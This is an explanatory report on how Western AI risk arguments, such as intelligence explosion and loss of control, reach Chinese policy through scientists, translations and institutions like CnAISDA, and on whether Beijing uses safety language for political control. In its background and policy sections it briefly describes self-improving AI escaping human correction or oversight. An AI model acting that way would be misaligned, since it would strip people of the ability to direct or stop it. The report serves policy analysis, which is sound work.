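# How Western AI forecasts and risk arguments reach Chinese policy, and how Chinese arguments return

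## Background: how ideas reach Chinese policy, and the terms used

In November 2026, Qing Yuan warned in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, that artificial intelligence (AI) could come to threaten human survival. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026), draws on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI and progress becomes very fast. The idea has a long history in English; the British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The source of the warning in *Qiushi* is less clear. It may have come from Western researchers, from Chinese scientists who had made the same argument for years, or from officials with their own reasons for wanting it published.

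Western forecasts and warnings about advanced AI reach China through news reports, translations and personal contact. Americans, in turn, cite Chinese plans and speeches when they argue about US policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but cannot unless China does, that China will not, and that America therefore cannot. The argument depends on a claim about Chinese intentions, and Thompson found that many people who make it first admit they are not experts on China.

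### Basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. There is no agreed test for whether either has been achieved, which is one reason forecasts differ so much.

Scaling is the practice of improving AI models by increasing their computing power, training data, and number of adjustable internal values. Around 2020 researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. In its simplest form, error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power and α is a small positive number, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion. A scaling forecast is a prediction that more of the same inputs will bring AGI or superintelligence by a stated time.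 This goes well beyond the curve, which does not determine which abilities appear at which level of error. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, predicted that an equivalent of AGI could arrive within 12 to 24 months, as the writer Johanna Costigan recounted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the usual argument linking the two, a system that improves itself may become more capable than its makers, who may then be unable to correct it if its goals differ from theirs. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, and his co-authors made this argument in 2021 and concluded that the outcome would be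 catastrophic without countermeasures. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes their paper and adds that AI scientists everywhere remain divided over how likely such a threat is and when it might come.

### Who writes what, and how much it counts

Chinese official texts are ranked both by legal force and by political weight, and the two rankings differ somewhat. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the legal ranking to sort 337,056 central documents issued between 1949 and 2023. National laws rank highest, followed by administrative regulations, mostly from the State Council (China's cabinet), and then ministry rules. The political ranking starts with the Party. According to *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), leaders give most weight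 to texts they have approved collectively: Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings. Drafters of a Congress report work through several thousand suggested revisions over a year.

A speech by one leader formally ranks below such texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) described the system that way six months before Xi Jinping took over the Party, and the gap has narrowed since. Wang describes Party regulations that now require officials to check policy documents against authoritative positions, including Xi's speeches. But Xi seldom supplies the details. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the early AI rules himself, and thinks he sets the general direction and leaves the rest to others.

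The table runs from most to least authoritative. The order of its first three rows is arguable, since Wang counts five-year plans among the collectively approved texts.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | An example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions | Drafting teams, with revisions by Party leaders | The July 2024 "Third Plenum" decision, with a clause on AI safety oversight |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi Jinping and his staff | Xi's July 2026 address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai |
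| Five-year plans | Party leaders and government planners; the legislature approves | The plan for 2026–2030 |
| State Council documents | The cabinet, sometimes jointly with the Central Committee | The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan |
| Ministry rules | Ministries and regulators, often several together | The 2022 rules on synthetic images, sound and text |
| Technical standards and guidance | Committees of officials, engineers and companies | The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 |
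| Party journals and newspapers | Staff writing teams, officials, invited scholars | *Qiushi*; *People's Daily* |
| State media | News agency staff and commentators | Xinhua's commentaries on Xi's speeches |
| Think-tank and academic commentary | Researchers, many of whom also advise ministries | Reports from Tsinghua University |
| Commercial media | News sites and portals | Guancha; Sina |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party and state body that regulates the internet, has written most of the binding rules on AI. According to Sheehan's 2023 study, the CAC drafts a rule with help from scholars at think tanks attached to other ministries, then brings those ministries in as co-signatories. Sheehan describes the whole process as a funnel with four layers: a real-world event creates a problem; Xi's priorities and Party ideology define it; scholars, journalists and companies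 debate solutions; and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. Proposals also move back and forth between the layers. Foreign ideas can enter most easily through the debate among scholars and companies, which Sheehan found unusually lively on AI because the questions were technical and no ministry had yet committed to a position.

A document's effect depends on its wording as well as its rank. Sun and colleagues build on co-author Yuen Yuen Ang's theory that central leaders deliberately mix clear orders with vague ones so that lower officials can experiment. A high-ranking text with a vague instruction may therefore change less, at first, than a ministry rule with a deadline. Most technical standards are voluntary, but a regulator can make one compulsory by citing it in a rule, so standards can also matter more than their place in the table suggests.

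An editorial in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, carries more authority than an article signed "commentator", which carries more than an ordinary signed piece. Party bodies also publish under pen names. According to the China Media Project, for example, writing groups at the Propaganda Department and the Party's financial commission use the name "Zhong Caiwen". Specialists sometimes disagree about how authoritative a pen name is. Wang treats the "Zhong Sheng" articles on foreign affairs as authoritative, while The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a later judgement by the China scholar Michael Swaine that they are at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative comment. The same guide ranks *Global Times*, a mass-market tabloid under *People's Daily*, near the bottom in authority, although Western reporters often quote it because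 it reacts fast.

*Qiushi* should be read with similar care. The issue reviewed in Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* opened with a speech by Xi, followed by articles by other writers. Yu (2026), *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), is one such article, written by the head of a government think tank. The Party's editors have approved articles of this kind, which gives them some weight, but they do not commit the Central Committee.

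Outsiders rarely see an idea enter Chinese policy. Wang explains that Party leaders argue in internal documents and publish only the result, often as a *tifa*, a fixed phrase that officials then repeat word for word to show loyalty. In early 2016 Xi called for a "world-class military". Air force theorists had been writing about a "world-class air force" a few years earlier, and Wang thinks it very likely that Xi's phrase grew out of their research. A foreign idea that entered through research reports would leave a similar trail, with some specialist papers followed by a gap and then a phrase in a speech. Lower officials' repetition of the phrase is poor evidence of what they believe. Qing Yuan's article reproduces, character for character, Xi's July 2026 sentence on human control of AI.

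### The channels

News summaries are the fastest route into China. On 8 September 2026 the American outlet Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *Global Times* summarised the report, and Guangming Online carried the summary on 10 September. By the next day, David Cowhig (2026) had translated it back into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The Chinese summary kept the researchers' caveat that they saw no imminent high-level threat, but ran under a headline about a "doomsday warning". Full translations take longer and preserve more of the argument. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought many of these worries to a general public, appeared in Chinese in 2015, a year after the English edition.

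Some ideas reach Chinese policy through scientists. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks, including extinction, with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Another co-author, Xue Lan, chaired an advisory body of China's science ministry. Sheehan argued in a 2024 article that such academics have more influence in Beijing than they would in Washington, because academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, while company executives dominate the American debate. One scientist, Gao Wen, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group. The think tank CSIS treats the topics of these sessions as a sign of leaders' priorities.

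Companies are also a channel. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 alongside leading foreign firms. When Chinese officials were alarmed about deepfakes, a worry that came from abroad, Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis". The 2022 rules addressed the worry but used Tencent's preferred term in their title. Sheehan writes elsewhere in his work on these rules that Chinese regulators are willing to adapt ideas from abroad, whether they come from a friend or a rival.

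Expert dialogues bring Chinese and Western participants together. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track II talks involve private experts only. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* describes discussions that ranged from loss of control to clarifying terms.

In the other direction, English readers depend on a few translation projects, including DigiChina and the newsletter ChinAI, whose subscribers vote on what its author translates next (*Around the Horn (26th episode)*). Chinese state media also publish in English, and sometimes they cover arguments that began abroad. After an open letter called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi discussed the subject with a *People's Daily* commentator, and China Daily's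 *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the conversation to foreign readers. In July 2026, four months before the article in *Qiushi*, Zeng also told a forum in Beijing that AI carried a standing risk of human extinction. The portal Sina ran Guancha's story about it, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), with his warning as the headline.

### Words that shift in translation

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). The Third Plenum decision of 2024 contains a short clause on AI *anquan*, which the Party's official English renders as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan offers the more literal "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". If "security" replaced "safety" in either version, the clause could be about hackers, spies or forbidden political content. Sheehan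 prefers "safety" because the clause appears near passages on disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological hazards, while AI-generated content comes up in another section. This placement is good evidence that the clause concerns large-scale public danger, but it does not show that the drafters had runaway AI in mind, and an official explainer published afterwards focused on jobs, privacy and international norms.

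通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI". The 2026–2030 plan encourages exploration of ways to develop it. In DigiChina's forum, the analyst Paul Triolo translated the term as "artificial general intelligence", which would put the declared goal of the American laboratories into China's main planning document. Costigan, in the same forum, translated it as "general-purpose AI", which would mean the goal is a versatile tool. Both translations fit the dictionary meaning, but Costigan has stronger evidence in the term's absence from the government's 2026 work report. The planners therefore did not treat the goal as urgent, whichever meaning they intended.

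失控 (*shikong*) means losing control, and the term can be used without specifying who loses control of what. In his July 2026 speech, quoted at length in Yuan's *人工智能向何处去？* ("Where is AI heading?", 2026), Xi said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against *shikong* must improve. If this is translated as "loss of control", Western safety researchers will take it to mean a system nobody can stop. "Getting out of hand" would also cover fraud, misuse and a disorderly market. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, which favours the narrower reading, but he said it directly after a call to prevent misuse. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech contrasted it with Western debates and their emphasis on existential risk from superintelligence.

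Qing Yuan warns that AI may develop goals at odds with human expectations during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). The phrase can mean an "intelligence explosion", the mechanism that Good and Gao described, in which AI improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst", in which case the warning may concern little more than the present AI boom. *Baofa* is the ordinary word for an eruption or outbreak, and Chinese also has 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb's explosion. But Qing Yuan writes earlier in the article that advanced AI agents already show continuing self-evolution, so the technical reading is more likely.

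"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is the hardest term to interpret. Xi said in 2018 that China must "ensure AI is safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", in Sheehan's translation. The word can describe a system that its operators can correct or switch off. It can also describe a system whose supply no foreign government can cut off, which is the usual meaning of the compound 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable". One contributor to Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), a collection in a Party periodical, applies that compound to key components that China cannot yet make for itself. Sheehan judged that in earlier years leaders who called for controllable AI were mostly thinking of national security and sovereignty.

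By 2026 the other sense was clearly in use. Xi ended one sentence of his Shanghai speech by demanding that AI remain under human control. Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI keep advancing human well-being and civilisation") repeated most of that sentence but ended it with 安全可控, "safe and controllable", as if the two endings were interchangeable. Even this compound does not reliably show which sense is meant, because Chinese banking regulators had used it a decade earlier in rules that favoured domestic computer equipment.

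### Four outcomes and four views

A resemblance between a Western idea and a Chinese text explains little by itself. *Adoption* means that a Chinese body took up a foreign idea and acted on it in a way it otherwise would not have. Proving adoption requires evidence of a contact, a date and some change in conduct, but much of the relevant record is internal. *Borrowing* means that a Chinese body used foreign wording without changing its aims. It may sign a declaration or repeat a phrase, but its rules, budgets and tests look the same afterwards.

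*Independent arrival* means that Chinese officials or scientists reached a similar position by dealing with their own problems. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, grew out of the Party's alarm in 2017 at news apps run by the technology company ByteDance. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but went ahead without it because the Act was late. *Rejection* means that Chinese writers know the foreign idea and argue against it. The *Hongqi Wengao* contributor who wrote about components also dismisses panic over machines replacing people as a misunderstanding of the technology, and urges China to give up the Western "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power and electricity. Rejection can take as much exposure to Western thinking as adoption does, so a hostile article is not evidence that the idea failed to reach China.

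Observers interpret this exchange of ideas in four main ways. Some think Western warnings, carried largely by scientists, have changed what Chinese policymakers fear and what they regulate. Others think Beijing uses the language of safety to pursue priorities it already had, above all social stability. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) identifies social stability as the more immediate worry there. A third view, common in Beijing, is that the warnings serve to hold China back. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have dismissed some of them as "fearmongering". The fourth view is that the race narrative, in which the United States and China compete to reach AGI first and the winner gains lasting dominance, is largely an American invention. *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter) argues that this narrative obscures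 how China actually deals with AI.

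## The view that Western warnings have influenced Chinese policy

The case for Western influence starts with China's first rules on news feeds and synthetic video, which have little to do with human extinction. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that academics, journalists, companies and even state media were absorbing foreign debates throughout the development of these rules. Others have extended the argument to catastrophic risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the worries of a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s led, by 2025, to a Chinese counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes.

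People who hold this view argue that Chinese experts pick up a foreign argument, adapt it to a problem officials already recognise, and pass it on when officials ask for help. None of them thinks that Beijing takes instructions from the West. Officials often ask for help, and the CAC, which knows how to control online content but has fewer specialists in the technology and law of AI, may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Some only comment, while others draft parts of the text.

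### How foreign debates reach regulators

Sheehan started with the finished rules, picked out terms and clauses that seemed out of place, and looked for where they had first appeared. He also talked to advisers who had worked on the drafts. He sorted what he found using the four layers of his funnel (real-world events, Party ideology, the "world of ideas" and the bureaucracy).

Article 20 of the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms is the oddest clause Sheehan traced. It protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, which is not an obvious concern for an internet regulator. The clause followed the growth of food delivery, which by 2020 employed about six million couriers. Chinese sociologists such as Sun Ping had surveyed couriers for years, building on the work of American scholars, including Nick Seaver's concept of "algorithms as culture". In September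 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used the sociologists' research in a long exposé of couriers who ran red lights to meet the apps' deadlines. It went viral, and state media joined the criticism. The complaint also suited Party doctrine and Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality. By the following August the CAC had put protections for these workers into its draft, and advisers on the regulation told Sheehan that the exposé was the reason. Public anger at the delivery companies was the main cause of the rule, while American scholars contributed, several steps earlier, a way of describing the problem.

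The same rules created a registry in which companies must describe their algorithms to the government. The foreign link here is more direct but also easier to doubt. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and the public part of the Chinese registry looks much like it. But the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a registry in 2016, after a scandal over medical advertisements on the search engine Baidu, and Chinese ministries already kept registers of many things, from building projects to the colours of cars. New York's directory also covers public agencies, whereas China's registry covers companies. Sheehan offers New York only as a possible source. At most, its directory probably gave advisers a working example of something they already wanted.

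Chinese policymakers can also learn of foreign law through lobbying documents. In a 2020 report, Tencent's research institute promoted the term "deep synthesis", surveyed American and European bills on deepfakes at length, and warned against regulating too fast. State media had never used the term before. Regulators later adopted both the term and the report's broad definition, which covered AI-written text as well as fake video, so Tencent may have helped to widen the rules it wanted to soften. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters.

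In all three cases, someone in China had a use for the foreign material, and regulators already had a problem of their own when it arrived. Warnings about superintelligence will have more difficulty influencing policy, because superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone whom a magazine could interview.

### The scientists who carried the warnings

Warnings about catastrophic AI reached China mainly through senior scientists, and most Chinese signatures on them date from 2023 onwards. In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from the most capable models at a summit in England. Its delegate, Wu Zhaohui, was a vice minister of science and former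 AI researcher. Several of the same senior scientists also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio leads at the British government's request.

The table lists the positions and signatures of six scientists, as described by Singer and colleagues, Sheehan, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

| Scientist | Posts and official access | International statements and reports |
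|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Leads Tsinghua's College of AI; received a public letter of praise from Xi | Co-wrote the 2023 paper on extreme AI risks; helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signs its statements |
| Xue Lan | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired a science ministry advisory body | Co-wrote the same paper; signed two of the Dialogues' first three statements |
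| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; sits on a national AI governance committee; directs Beijing's city-level safety institute | Signed the extinction statement; served on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Former president of Baidu | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory | Signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause |
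| Zhou Bowen | Directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory | Argues for more safety research, mostly in Chinese speeches and papers |

Xue has the most useful access, because he works on policy and advises the cabinet. In 2021 his advisory body published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control, and two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained the same requirement. Yao's influence comes from his scientific standing. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humanity would "certainly" be eliminated if it did nothing, a prediction few Western scientists would make so flatly.

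Huang's record shows that a signature can be a poor guide to what a person does. He wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015, and he co-wrote Gao Wen's 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. He signed the pause letter, but has since said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and his own laboratory has produced little safety research. Zhou came to the subject later but has done more about it. He proposes an "AI-45° law", by which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that he introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced him, but he could easily have thought of a diagonal line independently.

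These statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, though some may be a way of joining an international club of far-sighted scientists. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety experts, publishes an annual report on AI safety in China. According to a column in Jewish World Review, it found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia also found that concern had moved from what AI systems can say to what they can do. This is the best quantitative evidence that the subject has become established among researchers, but it does not measure official concern. In 2024, Sheehan found that leading Chinese companies published little safety work compared with their American competitors.

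Foreign researchers and Chinese standard-setters are sometimes involved in the same project. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Shifting risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"; Yang et al., 2026) is a Fudan University report written for the 2026 World AI Conference. Its advisers included a specialist from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helps write technical standards, and an engineer from the University of Manchester.

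### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily* printed a conversation between Zeng Yi and Peng Fei, one of its staff commentators, on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng's argument was close to the one Western safety researchers make. He described AGI as a tool with broad uses, and superintelligence as more like a living thing, whose thoughts people might be unable to follow. A small mismatch between its goals and human values, he said, could grow into a catastrophe. The standard way to make chatbots behave is to have people rate a model's answers and then train it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng thought this would probably fail on a superintelligence, and he hoped that such a system could develop empathy and moral intuition of its own.

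In the translation China Daily published in February, he concluded that it would be better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible mistake. He also praised China's official initiatives on AI governance and said they deserved to be promoted and put into practice worldwide.

This is very good evidence for the influence view. A signatory of the extinction statement made the Western case, including the case for slowing down, in the Central Committee's own newspaper. But a signed conversation commits the Party to much less than an editorial does, and the editors could have been testing the reaction to an idea. The praise for Beijing's initiatives gave them another reason to print it.

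### The founding of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the most concrete result that supporters of this view can cite. Singer and colleagues based their account of the association on dozens of interviews and a large survey of Chinese documents and media reports.

Chinese proposals for an AI safety institute clearly followed a foreign model. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the Bletchley summit, as government bodies that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, including Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. Rival groups in Beijing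 and Shanghai then began setting up institutes and websites, hoping to become the official one. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a China AI Development and Safety Research Network.

CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks, and the arrangement suited Beijing because nobody had to choose one body to lead. CnAISDA's founding document closely followed the three jobs Britain had given its institute (evaluation, research and standard-setting). It also called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. France and India had not mentioned loss of control when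 they announced their institutes, so on this point CnAISDA's founders stayed closer to Britain's original idea than they did.

CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with foreign institutes and give its members a common platform. It can also advise the government, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Fu wrote only that it had government support. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and it showed few signs of taking on the domestic work of the British institute, which had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. Some member organisations test models, including for help with making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of those tests is not always clear, and developers don't have to pass them. CnAISDA's name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. In 2025 its website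 existed only in English.

Singer and colleagues suggested the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation there, but a wish for international standing would explain that proposal at least as well as a fear of catastrophe. Outsiders have learned little about CnAISDA's work since then. Its founding therefore remains much better evidence that Western warnings influenced Chinese policy than anything it has done.

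### The comparison with climate policy

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) describes a precedent in which foreign warnings about climate change eventually changed Chinese policy. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its factories were outgrowing the power grid, and peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent. Officials argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for it. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, and others now describe AI safety in similar terms.

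Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and in 2006 they reported that it was already threatening ecosystems and food supplies. Leaders began to treat climate change as China's own problem. In 2011 they put clean technology at the centre of the five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan concludes that Beijing will take large AI risks seriously when it sees them as a domestic priority, even if its officials do not believe superintelligence is imminent.

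The climate precedent supports a modest version of the influence view. Foreign science brought climate change to Chinese policymakers' attention, but a Chinese study persuaded them to take it seriously. In a similar spirit, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Chinese scientists could measure droughts in China, whereas loss of control is still mostly a forecast. Cutting emissions also served Beijing's existing aims. China imports more oil and gas than any other country, so solar panels and electric cars made it more secure and gave it a huge export industry. Safety testing may prevent expensive failures, but it offers no comparable benefit, and China could lose ground to the United States by slowing AI development.

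Speed is a further difficulty. Eighteen years passed between the founding of the climate panel and the Chinese assessment. Even then, China accepted the science without accepting limits. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then China's president, was still saying that developing countries must put economic growth first.

For now, unemployment looks more like a domestic priority than any other AI risk. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes fears of job losses spreading over two years from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as he can tell, to senior officials. Workers can see the threat to their jobs without foreign warnings.

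### Does access amount to influence?

The main objection to this view is that officials can listen to scientists without being persuaded. Chinese leaders hear from many scientists, including sceptics, and cannot be following all of their advice. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, lectured the Standing Committee of the national legislature on AI, in a talk that DigiChina translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Zhu Songchun, a sceptic who heads an AI institute at Peking University, sits on the national committee of China's main political advisory conference. In a talk that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he called the race a struggle to control the narrative more than a technological one.

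The Carnegie researchers themselves acknowledge that most of the official acts in this account also have another explanation. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no new requirements, and Sheehan notes that Beijing has long feared exclusion from international rule-making. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, a Politburo study session warned of unprecedented risks from AI. Singer and colleagues see this as a hint that the CnAISDA group may be shaping leaders' thinking, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

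Chinese policy has sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the warnings. In April 2023 the CAC published strict draft rules on generative AI. Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement in May, but the final rules, issued in July, were much less restrictive because leaders wanted economic growth after the pandemic lockdowns. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy has gone through cycles since 2017, following Beijing's view of its own technological and economic position. If they are right, the scientists' warnings have most effect when leaders think China is strong enough to be cautious. Sheehan also quotes a Party maxim that advisers still invoke: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

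These objections are weaker against CnAISDA than against the other cases. Beijing is very unlikely to have set up a self-described AI safety institute if Britain and the United States had not done so first. This counts as adoption by the test of contact, date and changed conduct, but the change was in China's diplomacy, and it has not led to new testing requirements for Chinese developers.

The record of 2026 is similarly uneven. In September Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Two months later, *Qiushi* published the warning about human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, though jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. *What Does China Think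 About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism about a slowdown outside government but not outright rejection, much as in the United States. Official writers have become more willing to repeat the scientists' account of the risk, but have so far left out the response that Zeng proposed in January.

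## The view that China uses safety language for its own priorities

Sceptics of the influence view argue that the Party had its own idea of AI *anquan* (safety or security) before the foreign warnings arrived. Political stability was always central to that idea, they say, and foreign terms were later added to it. In their view, this explains the gap between what official writers say about AI risk and what regulators ask of developers. It also means that a Chinese official and a Western researcher can sign the same sentence about safe AI and mean different things by it.

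### The case against convergence

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's media and language, argued against what he saw as a growing belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. He was responding to Sheehan, who had argued that official Chinese uses of "AI safety" were starting to include existential risk, and to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." He was also responding to Singer, who saw a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

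Colville compared the pledge with a set of standards that the CAC released three months later. Both call for "red-teaming", in which developers attack their own model with difficult questions to find its faults. The standards require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 such questions, covering 31 risks, and to update it every month. Some of these risks would be familiar to a Western tester, but violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed, come first. These include undermining national unity and social stability.

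One of the main drafting bodies helped write a set of sample questions for testing models. Some test whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or a work of public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. The standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. Colville concludes that the standards are a fair guide to what the signatories meant by "safety".

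He also asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored alternatives. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

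Colville's most serious charge is that the two ideas of safety can conflict directly. Some Western researchers consider it a catastrophic risk for AI to help an authoritarian government shape public opinion. By their definition, a model could be dangerous for the same reasons it passed the Chinese test.

The overlap between the pledge and the standards is much better evidence than the chatbot answers. Asking three models a handful of questions shows that the content rules work, which few people doubted. A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan may still have been carefully tested for whether it would help someone make biological weapons. The standards also apply to services that answer the public, so their focus on answers is to be expected. But Colville did identify an important asymmetry. A Chinese developer has to satisfy the CAC on politics before it can legally launch a model, and he found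 no comparable pressure over catastrophic risk.

### Control against speed

Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological rivalry, builds a general account of the two countries' debates from this asymmetry. She argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, asking what a new model might do, whether it could escape human oversight, and how much testing it needs before release. She sees the Chinese debate as a trade-off between control and speed, in which the immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order.

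"Speed" also means something different in each country. American arguments are mostly about how fast the best models improve, while Chinese industrial policy gives exceptional weight to how fast businesses and public services adopt them, as in the government's "AI+" plan. On Lee's account, Beijing might hold back a harmless chatbot that produces politically unwelcome answers but approve a powerful coding model that doesn't produce political content. It would hardly see a proposal to slow frontier research as an answer to the problem. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both the warnings and the rejection in September, and Lee sees no contradiction between them.

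She assigns each side of the debate to parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and domestic political security, favours control, as does the CAC, which sets content rules and requires algorithm filings and labels for synthetic media. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favour speed. So do local officials, because they want to show off new computing centres and high adoption rates.

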